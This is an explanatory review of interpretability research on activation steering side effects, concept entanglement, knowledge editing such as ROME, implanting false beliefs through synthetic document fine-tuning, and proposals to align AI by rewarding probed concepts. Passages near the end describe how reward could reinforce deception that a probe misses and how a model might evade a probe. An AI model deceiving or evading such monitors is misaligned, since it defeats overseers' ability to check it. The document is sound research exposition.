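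The opposite political shifts count against any simple explanation in which truthfulness overlaps with one side's opinions. The overlap could differ between the two models, or the vectors could have picked up different chance patterns in the data. A comparison within Llama supports the second possibility. Two methods aimed to reduce unsupported factual claims, but one made the model more faithful to documents it was given and the other made it less faithful. The methods also added their vectors at different tokens, so the vectors' directions may not explain the whole difference.

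By default, the benchmark rejects any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Stronger steering may cause this by taking activations out of their normal range, but it also increases any overlap.

Siu and colleagues suggest that entanglement may come from superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share dimensions. They present this as a hypothesis that their measurements can't test.

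### When side effects run in only one direction

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each steering vector across the range of strengths where the model still wrote normal text, generating about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations can't by itself explain the results at these strengths.

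A single pattern, running mostly from brief answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64% of the variance in the table of effects. Raising it made the model show more initiative, explain more and be less concise. Some of this is surely part of what those behaviours involve rather than a confusion between features. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

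Two traits also often affected each other in opposite ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

This asymmetry can arise when the direction that causes a trait differs from the direction used to read it. Suppose thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the reading direction (1, −0.8), while disclosing uncertainty has the steering vector (0.2, 1) and the reading direction (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then raises the reading for disclosing uncertainty by 0.5, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.6 (0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6).

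The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict when their side effects on each other have opposite signs. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. A steering vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can therefore still weaken refusal. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how steering would change the activations at a later layer, then applying a probe for each behaviour to the result. Among the largest predicted effects, this method gave the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

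A table like this could also help detect a change of role. A researcher could make one before and after training a model against a toxicity probe. If the toxicity vector affected different behaviours after training, that would be better evidence of a changed role than a rotated direction. The researcher would need to use steering strengths at which both models still write normally, and would again need a control copy.

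### Steering compared with asking

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by asking for the change in the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma 2 models. Their tests cover fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, bias and resistance to attacks, among other things. No activation-steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than the better prompting method did without causing larger side effects overall. One of the strongest steering methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered scores on the other tests, rescaled to a common range, by an average of 0.12. That average gives eleven measures equal weight, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

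Prompting may have an advantage because the model computes all its activations from text, which should keep them closer to their normal range. Results in other languages fit this explanation. On the smaller model, steering with the difference of averages raised the concept score by 0.31 points both in English and in four other languages, but fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the others. With prompting, fluency fell by about 0.01 points in English and 0.02 in the other languages.

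But distance from the normal range can't explain every side effect. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on tests unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Simply disturbing the model would be unlikely to help in one direction and hurt in the other, so Yang and colleagues attribute these cases to concepts that are entangled in the model.

Training can also change what steering does. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 study of social bias, found that steering against stereotypes reduced stereotyped outputs in pre-trained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. An overall score could hide this difference. The feature's role may have changed, or the vectors may have estimated the feature less accurately in the fine-tuned models.

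### Models that confuse moral and grammatical goodness

Some side effects may reflect a confusion that the model already has. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied this with moral, grammatical and economic value. They started with 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and wrote four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors. This gave 68 sentences whose morality and grammar varied independently. A second set of 68 kept the actions but added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch.

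People easily distinguished morality from grammar. One group rated the morality of the sentences and another rated their grammar, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.05. When models rated the same sentences on both scales, the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.33 for Gemma-2 9B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement money on clean water, even though the version printed in the paper contains a small mistake.

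The confusion went mostly one way. The models' moral ratings matched people's closely and ignored grammar, but their grammar ratings depended partly on morality. Their estimates of an object's price often did too:

| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
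| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues found the effect mainly in models with public weights. The large recent closed models they tested hardly showed it, but GPT-3.5 showed it even though it is also closed. Some models with public weights, such as GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, distinguished the kinds of value almost perfectly. So the effect isn't inevitable, and public weights themselves probably don't cause it.

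The correlation was still 0.40 when Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on sentences that were about equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar. This test addressed the objection that the models were just giving low ratings to unusual text, since immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual. The researchers also found almost no relationship between a model's size and its degree of confusion, which they take as evidence against superposition. That inference is weaker, because a larger model may also represent more concepts and be just as crowded.

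The confusion also appeared in the models' activations. Cho and colleagues computed a morality vector from the difference between 48 good actions and 48 bad ones, and made vectors for grammar and price the same way. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' scores on the morality and grammar vectors correlated at 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one, so the model can't be using one "good" direction for everything at every layer.

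### What the double ablation shows

To test whether the moral information was causing the confusion, Cho and colleagues intervened on three models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B, while they rated the sentences. They replaced each activation with

*h* − α(*h*·*u*)*u*,

where *u* is the morality direction. Ordinary ablation uses α = 1. They used α = 2, which they call double ablation, because α = 1 had not changed moral ratings reliably in their checks. With α = 2, a moral reading of 3 becomes −3.

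In all three models, double ablation of the morality direction at some middle layers brought grammar ratings closer to people's and price ratings closer to actual prices. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change consistently. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the grammar and price judgements.

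Double ablation reverses the moral reading rather than removing it, so the removal of morality doesn't explain why the models judged grammar better. Suppose a model's grammar rating is *G* + 0.6*M*, where *G* is the true grammatical quality and *M* is the moral value. If all the influence of *M* passes through the morality direction, ordinary ablation gives *G*, a perfect rating. Double ablation gives *G* − 0.6*M*, which is as distorted as the original rating, but in favour of immoral sentences.

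Double ablation helps if only some of the moral information passes through that direction. If half of it arrives by other routes, ordinary ablation leaves *G* + 0.3*M*, while double ablation gives *G* + 0.3*M* − 0.3*M* = *G*, because the reversed half cancels the half that ordinary ablation misses. One result supports this reading: after double ablation in the middle layers, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, down from 0.92. If all the moral information had passed through the reversed direction, the correlation should have become strongly negative. The experiment supports a causal link between moral information and the other judgements, but it doesn't show that one direction holds the model's whole concept of morality.

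### A confusion that came before the intervention

Cho and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from pre-training text, in which people use "good" for deeds, sentences and purchases. A model that learns which words appear together might then encode these kinds of value in partly the same way. In support, they found correlated readings in the base versions of all three models, which had only been pre-trained, so later training can't have been necessary for the effect. However, the size of the correlations differed significantly between the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B.

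This narrows down when the confusion arose, but it doesn't test whether the ambiguity of "good" caused it. Other parts of pre-training could have caused it, and the study didn't vary the text. One could train two small models on the same text, but in one copy replace "good" with a different word for each of its moral, grammatical and economic senses. If the explanation is right, the model trained on that copy should confuse those senses less. The explanation also has to account for why some models hardly show the effect, since they presumably learned from text with the same ambiguous words.

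Cho and colleagues also propose a link to emergent misalignment. If a model encodes several kinds of badness close together before fine-tuning, training it to write insecure code could easily affect its moral behaviour too. They haven't tested this yet.

Whatever its origin, the confusion was present before anyone steered or ablated these models. The same could be true of any value concept a developer attaches a reward to. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings already follow moral content with a correlation of 0.45. If someone rewarded the model for a high reading on its morality vector and then measured that same correlation, they might wrongly conclude that the reward had distorted the model's idea of grammar.

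## Editing one fact and disturbing others

If a concept's meaning depends partly on its relations to other concepts, then changing one relation could disturb the rest. Steering can't show whether this happens to a model's stored relations, because it doesn't change the weights. A knowledge edit changes a model's weights with the aim of altering one stored fact, such as who someone's sibling is. It involves no reward, but the researcher knows which fact should change and can check related facts.

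### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves facts such as the Space Needle's location. They ran each prompt normally and then again with noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single activation to its value from the first run. Restoring the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately.

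ROME treats a matrix *W* in one feed-forward part as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and the value *Wk* carries what the model recalls about that subject to later layers. ROME finds the edited subject's key *k*\* by averaging over short random texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a KL penalty that keeps the model's idea of what kind of thing the subject is. The new matrix is

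*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

*C* records which keys are common, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. Of all the matrices that do this, ROME's has the smallest total squared error on the other stored keys, but the error is rarely zero. Any other key *k* receives this share of the change:

share = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

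Suppose *C* is the identity matrix, the edited key is (1, 0) and another subject's key is (0.6, 0.8). The share is 0.6, so the second subject receives 60% of a change meant for the first. A subject with the key (0, 1) receives none of it.

A better estimate of *C* protects common keys at the expense of rare ones. If *C* is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], keys whose two numbers have the same sign are more common than keys whose numbers have opposite signs. The share for (0.6, 0.8) then falls to 20%, but the share for (0.6, −0.8) rises from 60% to 100%. In either case, the side effects depend on how much the keys overlap, and the formula doesn't account for whether two facts are logically related.

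### Missing consequences and unwanted changes

An edit can fail to change facts that ought to follow from it, and it can change facts that ought to stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits that tests for both. A ripple effect is the change that an edit to one fact causes, or should cause, in related facts. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

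| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Nicholas as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
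| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The first four criteria concern changes that should happen, and the last two concern facts that should survive. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two other editing methods on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only successful edits and questions whose original answers the model had known, yet average accuracy was only 38% to 66%. Both kinds of failure were common with ROME on GPT-2 XL, where accuracy was 26.5% for logical generalisation and 37.6% for relation specificity.

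When an edit failed to update a related fact correctly, it usually still changed the model's answer about that fact. Among 200 such failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%.

The models did better when the new fact was in the prompt and the weights stayed the same. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Vicuna-7B then answered 87.3% of a set of multi-step questions, compared with 12.2% after a ROME edit. These models could therefore often work out the consequences of a fact when it was in the prompt. They may not be able to do so when the fact is edited into the weights. If a model stores a person's language separately from their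 citizenship, changing the citizenship doesn't have to affect the language.

### Which facts move together

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for something that predicts where an edit will spread. For an original fact with question *q* and answer *a*, and a related fact with question *q*′ and answer *a*′, they computed

GradSim = cos(∇P(*a*|*q*), ∇P(*a*′|*q*′)),

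which is the cosine version of the inner product between gradients described earlier. Qin and colleagues compared it with how well ROME and MEMIT, an extension of ROME to many facts at once, updated the related facts in RippleEdits. The correlation was as high as 0.85.

GradSim also helps explain illogical ripples. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a fact and its negation were very similar, so raising the probability of "Syria" after one sentence also raised it after the other. The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks, an error that Qin and colleagues call over-rippling. For that question, the answer "Syria" had a much higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than "Arabic" did. When Qin and colleagues edited a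 bilingual model in English or Chinese and asked about the fact in the other language, the similarity was close to zero and the edit seldom carried over.

In these cases, gradient similarity (GradSim) predicted the edit's effects better than logic did. But these results are correlations, and they disappeared for facts that should have stayed the same, so GradSim did little to predict collateral damage in that study.

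Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, predicted collateral changes better by comparing activations instead of gradients. They took the cosine between two facts' activations at the last token of each subject's name, in a middle layer of the unedited model. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this cosine and how much the second fact changed when the first was edited was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. The pairs included facts from unrelated subjects.

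Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which probably raised the correlations above what random pairs would give. The result is still what we would expect from ROME's formula, because the share of the change that a second subject receives depends on the overlap between keys. Both kinds of similarity exist before the edit, so the intervention exposes an entanglement that was already there, as it did in the models that confused moral and grammatical goodness.

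### A model with three rings

These experiments test individual facts, so they don't show what happens to a whole system of relations. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (ICML 2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues built a model whose relations they knew completely. They arranged 2,048 entities, which are numbered tokens, in three rings, each in a different random order. Every ring has eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction. The facts on a ring constrain each other. For example, moving two steps clockwise must lead to the same entity as moving one step clockwise twice.

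They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, on random walks through these facts. For many pairs of mirror-image facts, such as "B is one step clockwise from A" and "A is one step anticlockwise from B", they left one fact out of training. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen, depending on the ring, and did equally well on the ones left out. It also combined two relations correctly 79% to 94% of the time. In plots of its activations, the entities lay on rings in the right order.

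They then used ROME to change one fact at a time. If the entity one step clockwise from A is B, an edit might replace B with the entity two steps further round the ring, which is an edit of distance 2. To measure the damage, they computed the distances between the activations of every pair of entities before the edit, in a table *D*₀, and after it, in a table *D*₁. The distortion is

*R* = ‖*D*₁ − *D*₀‖ / ‖*D*₀‖,

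where ‖*D*‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Rotating or shifting all the activations together gives *R* = 0, so simple relocation doesn't count as damage. If two entities swap places, *R* is above zero. These are the averages for edits of each distance:

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion, edited ring | 1.80 | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 |
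| Change in recall, edited ring (points) | −1.5 | −67.0 | −77.1 | −77.9 |
| Distortion, a separate ring | 1.84 | 21.89 | 26.52 | 28.68 |
| Change in recall, a separate ring (points) | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |

A single edit of distance 2 or more destroyed most of the model's knowledge, including facts on a ring unrelated to the edit. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. Distortion increases with distance, mostly between distances 1 and 2.

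Edits that corrected a fact the model had learned wrongly also reduced recall, by about 22 points on average. The ring survived in some corrected models and collapsed into clumps in others, and *R* was closely related to the loss of accuracy (*r*² = 0.905). This relationship matters because *R* alone could mislead. If every distance doubled, *R* would be 1 even though the rings had kept their shape.

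Among the studies discussed so far, this is the most direct evidence that a local change can damage a concept's relations to others. The researchers had specified every relation, so they knew which ones the edit should have left unchanged. They changed one association, varied how far it moved, and measured both the geometry and the answers that depend on that geometry. The entities have no content apart from their places on the three rings, so if a concept's role determines its meaning, an entity that loses its place also loses its meaning.

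The experiment is less conclusive about why this happens. A longer move probably needs a larger change to the weights, and a large enough change might damage any network. Adding random rank-one updates of the same size would test this. The model also has to represent thousands of entities with only 24 numbers in each activation, so the keys must overlap a lot. Nishi and colleagues attribute the damage to facts that share parts of the representation, though they don't claim to have proved that distortion causes the loss of accuracy.

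Newer editing methods distorted the edited ring less than ROME did. At distance 4, distortion was 27.90 with ROME, 8.78 with MEMIT, 7.68 with AlphaEdit and 6.41 with PMET. But recall on that ring still fell by 55 to 69 points with the newer methods, so reducing distortion by more than two-thirds preserved much less than two-thirds of the accuracy. The newer methods did better at corrections. On a separate ring, a correction with PMET lowered recall by only 2 points.

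### From the toy model to Llama and Mamba

Months also form a ring in the activations of large language models. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct false facts about them. January plus eight months is September, but the edits changed the answer to August, July or June, which are one, two and three months off. The further the false answer was from the correct one, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The distortion also grew with distance in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer, but the researchers couldn't run the reasoning test on it.

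Each of these models received 36 false facts in succession, so the result doesn't show that a single edit shatters a large model. A test on GPT-2 XL did use single edits, each moving one of 25 European cities to a wrong country. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's representation caused about 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest one. This effect is in the predicted direction but far smaller than the twelvefold increase between distances 1 and 2 in the toy model.

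Larger evaluations also suggest that one edit does little harm to a pre-trained model but many edits do a lot. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found only minor side effects from single edits. After 1,000 successive edits with ROME, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 0.1% of the edited questions and scored zero on a test of whether unrelated answers had stayed the same. Averaged across the six methods, the models retained about 10% of the edits.

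Even single edits succeeded less often than earlier papers had suggested. Those papers reported success rates of around 96%, but edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat correctly answered only 38.5% of real questions that the model had previously got wrong. Much of the gap arose because earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words as it answered and ignored everything it wrote beyond the length of the correct answer. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, letting the model finish its answer lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8%. One edited model gave the right name, Mary Kom, then discussed her boxing career, which had nothing to do with the question.

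Recent work on editing supports the link between distortion and damage, with some reservations. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more an edit enlarges parts of the representation relative to their original scale, the worse the model generally performs on edited, related and unrelated facts. Large distortion doesn't always lead to failure, so the paper treats it as a sign of risk. *ManiEdit* (2026) tries to reduce the risk by moving only a small region of the representation and preserving the shape of the rest.

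The old fact can also survive an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that masking a single small set of weights restored the original answer for over 80% of the edits used to find that set, and for 70% of other edits. The model had therefore kept the old fact, and the edit had mostly stopped it from reaching the output.

### How deeply a model accepts a new fact

A developer can also implant a fact by training a model on many documents that treat it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with AlphaEdit and with the most convincing prompts they could find. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news stories, while others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, contradicted basic science. For each fact, they tested whether the model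 applies it in other tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether a model applied it, the researchers asked for smart-oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, often teaching the model one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompting and document training usually passed, except on the most absurd facts. When a second model argued against the false fact over four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, while the models trained on documents usually defended it.

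The researchers fitted a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements, but it didn't reveal this difference in how the facts functioned when someone challenged them. After either prompting or document training, the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real one as false for most kinds of fact.

Slocum and colleagues then looked for any linear direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and tested probes on topics excluded from the probes' training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model rejects a claim, because the probe might detect a feature of the training documents, such as an unusual number of words expressing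 surprise.

Document training's success is less surprising because the documents describe a whole world in which the false fact holds, including some of its consequences, so the model doesn't have to infer everything from one sentence. But this can't explain all of the success, because writing oven software is quite different from reading articles about cakes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on similar documents to accept whatever facts the prompt supplies. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models abandoned the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about one particular fact.

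### When the right consequences are unclear

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows what should follow from an edit, although all these evaluations assume that someone does. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both are something else. If it learns that the moon is made of cheese, it's unclear whether it should conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese or that they lied about what they brought back. The right conclusion also depends on what else the model treats as true, which evaluations of edits don't usually check.

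This is a good objection to some of the tests above. A person who becomes a Syrian citizen may well keep speaking English, so a model that doesn't switch to "Arabic" hasn't necessarily failed. RippleEdits has a similar problem with its main example. Prince's mother stays the same when he gains a brother, Nicholas, but one of the rules for generating test questions would give him Nicholas's mother. Both are reasonable, depending on whether Nicholas is a full brother or a half-brother. The problem is probably worse for values. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements. If an edit makes a model approve of lying to a friend, it isn't obvious whether the model should also approve of lying to a stranger.

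The objection is much weaker against representation shattering. A false fact about one ring contradicts other facts on that ring, so the right answers there are debatable. But the other two rings are independent of it, so their facts clearly should not change. Correcting a false fact is also a clear case, because it makes the model's facts more consistent.

Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the correct effects of an edit are known. They trained a transformer from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. For each edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have afterwards. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from these, so the edits did not carry over correctly to related facts.

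### What carries over to rewards

The overlap calculation also applies to rewards. Suppose a rewarded text uses the key (1, 0) at some layer. The gradient for *W* is then a list of numbers multiplied by that key, so an ordinary gradient step changes the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 60% as much as the value for (1, 0), the same share as in ROME when *C* is the identity matrix. Rewarding a model for one use of a concept can therefore disturb related concepts.

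The size of the damage is much less likely to carry over to reinforcement learning. ROME forces one key to take a new value in a single update, and nothing afterwards repairs the side effects. Reinforcement learning takes many small steps over many prompts. If a step damages something the model needs to earn its reward, later steps will tend to restore it, and a KL penalty discourages other changes in the texts it covers. Neither the reward nor the penalty protects a relation that those texts don't involve. If training never touches on the law, for example, a model could keep its concept of toxicity intact for replies to users but lose the connection between toxicity and the laws on harassment.

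A reward also doesn't have to contradict anything the model has learned. Most of the edits in the ring experiment contradicted something it had learned, which may explain part of the damage, but ROME's corrections didn't and still lowered recall. Document training is probably closer to reward-based training than ROME is, since both change the weights gradually and in varied contexts. Document training also left facts much better connected than AlphaEdit did.

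The ring model would be well suited to measuring the difference. A researcher could reward it for naming a new neighbour until it does so as reliably as after a ROME edit, then compute *R* and recall on the other two rings. If those rings stay intact, ROME's abrupt update probably caused the earlier damage. If they shatter again, the crowding is probably enough to cause it. A second run with a KL penalty on prompts from only one of those two rings would show whether the protection extends to the other.

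## Giving an AI values by rewarding a concept

Most of the training described so far aimed at one habit, such as writing toxic text or making up facts. Some alignment researchers hope to use similar tools more ambitiously, by finding a concept that an AI has already learned, such as human wellbeing, and making the AI care about it. This works only if the concept stays roughly the same once the AI has a reason to pursue it.

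### A person who comes to love the moon

Steven Byrnes explains the idea with a story in *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023). The person you admire most says that the moon is the best thing there is, and you come to believe it. You look at the moon more often, perhaps collect moon-themed cards, and volunteer when NASA wants astronauts for a lunar trip. If a villain plans to blow up the moon, you want to stop him. Nobody had to teach you each of these responses separately. Your idea of the moon hasn't changed, but you now feel strongly positive about it, and that feeling carries over to other thoughts that involve the moon.

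On Byrnes's simplified account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value, which he calls valence. The value of a complicated thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the moon has a value of 10 and posters have a value of 0, a moon poster has a value of 5 when the two are weighted equally. Imagining the villain's plan takes two steps, one with the moon and one without it, so the value falls from 10 to 0. Byrnes suspects that the fall itself makes the thought unpleasant, though he is unsure of the details.

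The plan would do the same to a future AI whose learning resembles the brain's. An AI that has seen a lot of human language will have some concept of "human flourishing". Developers would find the matching neural activity and set its value very high, and perhaps set every other value to zero. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this would lead to a good future, but he has no strong reason to believe it wouldn't.

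Even finding the concept is difficult. Developers could show the AI videos and note which neurons respond when a character says "human flourishing", but those neurons might represent a person saying the words. Byrnes would therefore check when else the neurons are active and what they connect to. He thinks "I am being helpful" would be harder to find, because developers would have to identify when the AI was being sincerely helpful, and an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way.

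The plan is to edit the value directly. A developer could instead reward the AI whenever its concept of flourishing is active, so that the AI learns the value. The edit happens once, whereas a reward can keep changing what the AI wants.

### Why reward might leave a concept alone

Byrnes's defence of such rewards in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* depends on keeping beliefs and desires in separate parts of the system. Let *b* be the activity that represents the AI's current beliefs, and θ the weights that produce it. Byrnes suggests thinking of desire as a weighted sum of that activity, *V* = *w*·*b*. Errors in predicting the world change θ. Rewards change only *w*, for example by the rule

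new *w* = *w* + η(*R* − *V*)*b*,

where *R* is the reward and η is the learning rate. This rule is simpler than the ones Byrnes has in mind, but it is enough to show the argument.

Suppose the first number in *b* represents the belief that people are flourishing, the second represents reading a cheerful report, and *b* is (2, 1). A probe reads the first number and gives a reward of 2. If *w* starts at (0, 0) and η is 0.1, the update changes *w* to (0.4, 0.2). The AI now finds the thought of people flourishing attractive. The reward can't change how the AI encodes flourishing, so *b* is still (2, 1). The update also gives some value to cheerful reports, because the AI happened to be reading one.

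A language model has no such division, because training on prediction and training on reward adjust the same weights. Byrnes therefore still opposes rewards of this kind for language models, unless interpretability gets so good that no problematic thought can escape detection.

Even with the separation, reward can reinforce a kind of deception that the probe misses, as Byrnes notes in a later correction. The AI could arrive at it gradually, since a version that the probe only partly detects could earn enough reward to lead it there. Its concept of deception may remain just as accurate, while the reward favours deceptive plans that don't activate the part of the concept that the probe reads.

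### How desires still influence beliefs

Byrnes had described other indirect routes in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023). People don't keep opening an empty wallet hoping to find it full, because seeing that it's empty corrects their wishful thinking. But they can choose what they look at, so someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for stories about violent socialists and read the top 50. Ordinary learning from those stories then produces a sincere belief, even though desire never changed the belief directly.

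This is less of a problem when mistakes hurt the person who makes them. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since they get wet if they are wrong. Mistaken political beliefs rarely have such immediate consequences for the person who holds them. An AI's belief that distant people are flourishing could be more like a political belief, unless the AI's tasks regularly depend on getting it right.

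Desire can also change the boundaries of a concept. Byrnes argues that the brain treats feelings of good and bad as a kind of sense data, so people tend to group things partly by how they feel about them. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Byrnes gives "flourishing" as an example of a word whose meaning already includes a positive feeling. If reward trains an AI to respond positively to quiet, obedient people, it may start to classify them as flourishing.

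That would actually change the concept's scope, and it could happen without any gradient passing through a probe. Separating beliefs from desires therefore protects a concept from direct changes by reward, but not from changes through experience. A designer could try to prevent the regrouping by not feeding the value signal back into the AI's model of the world. Byrnes guesses that there is no practical way to completely stop desires from influencing beliefs without making the AI much less competent. He also expects a sufficiently smart AI to recognize that accurate beliefs are useful and learn habits that correct for these biases.

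### Building the separation into a language model

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post suggests separating desires from beliefs with gradient routing, a technique that blocks parts of the gradient so that a given training signal changes only chosen weights. Rewards based on a probe would then change the weights responsible for desires but not those responsible for beliefs.

In the earlier model with two weights, one ordinary step of training lowered both *a*, the feature's reading on a hostile prompt, and *v*, which set how strongly the feature led to an insult. If the developer blocks the gradient to *a*, the same step still lowers *v* from 1 to 0.79, but *a* stays at 2, and the chance of an insult falls from 88% to 83%. With further training, *v* becomes negative and insults become rare, but the feature still detects the hostile prompt as well as before. Training has changed only the feature's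 role, which is what a developer would want here.

The commenter says it isn't clear whether a real language model has weights that would count as desires, or how to create them without making the model less capable. Developers might have to separate these weights from the rest during pre-training, or they might be able to find such a division afterwards. The commenter also asks whether the model could still learn to evade the probe in a more indirect way.

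Training can avoid directly changing the layer that the probe reads only if all the trainable weights come after that layer. But a language model takes its own output as input, so text produced by those later weights also passes through the earlier layers. The model could therefore learn to influence its own beliefs by writing a reassuring sentence, which the unchanged earlier layers would process like any other text.

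Unlike a frozen copy, gradient routing would protect the concept the trained model uses from being changed by reward, while letting training on prediction keep improving it. The probe might then need occasional refitting, because learning about the world can change how the model represents the concept.

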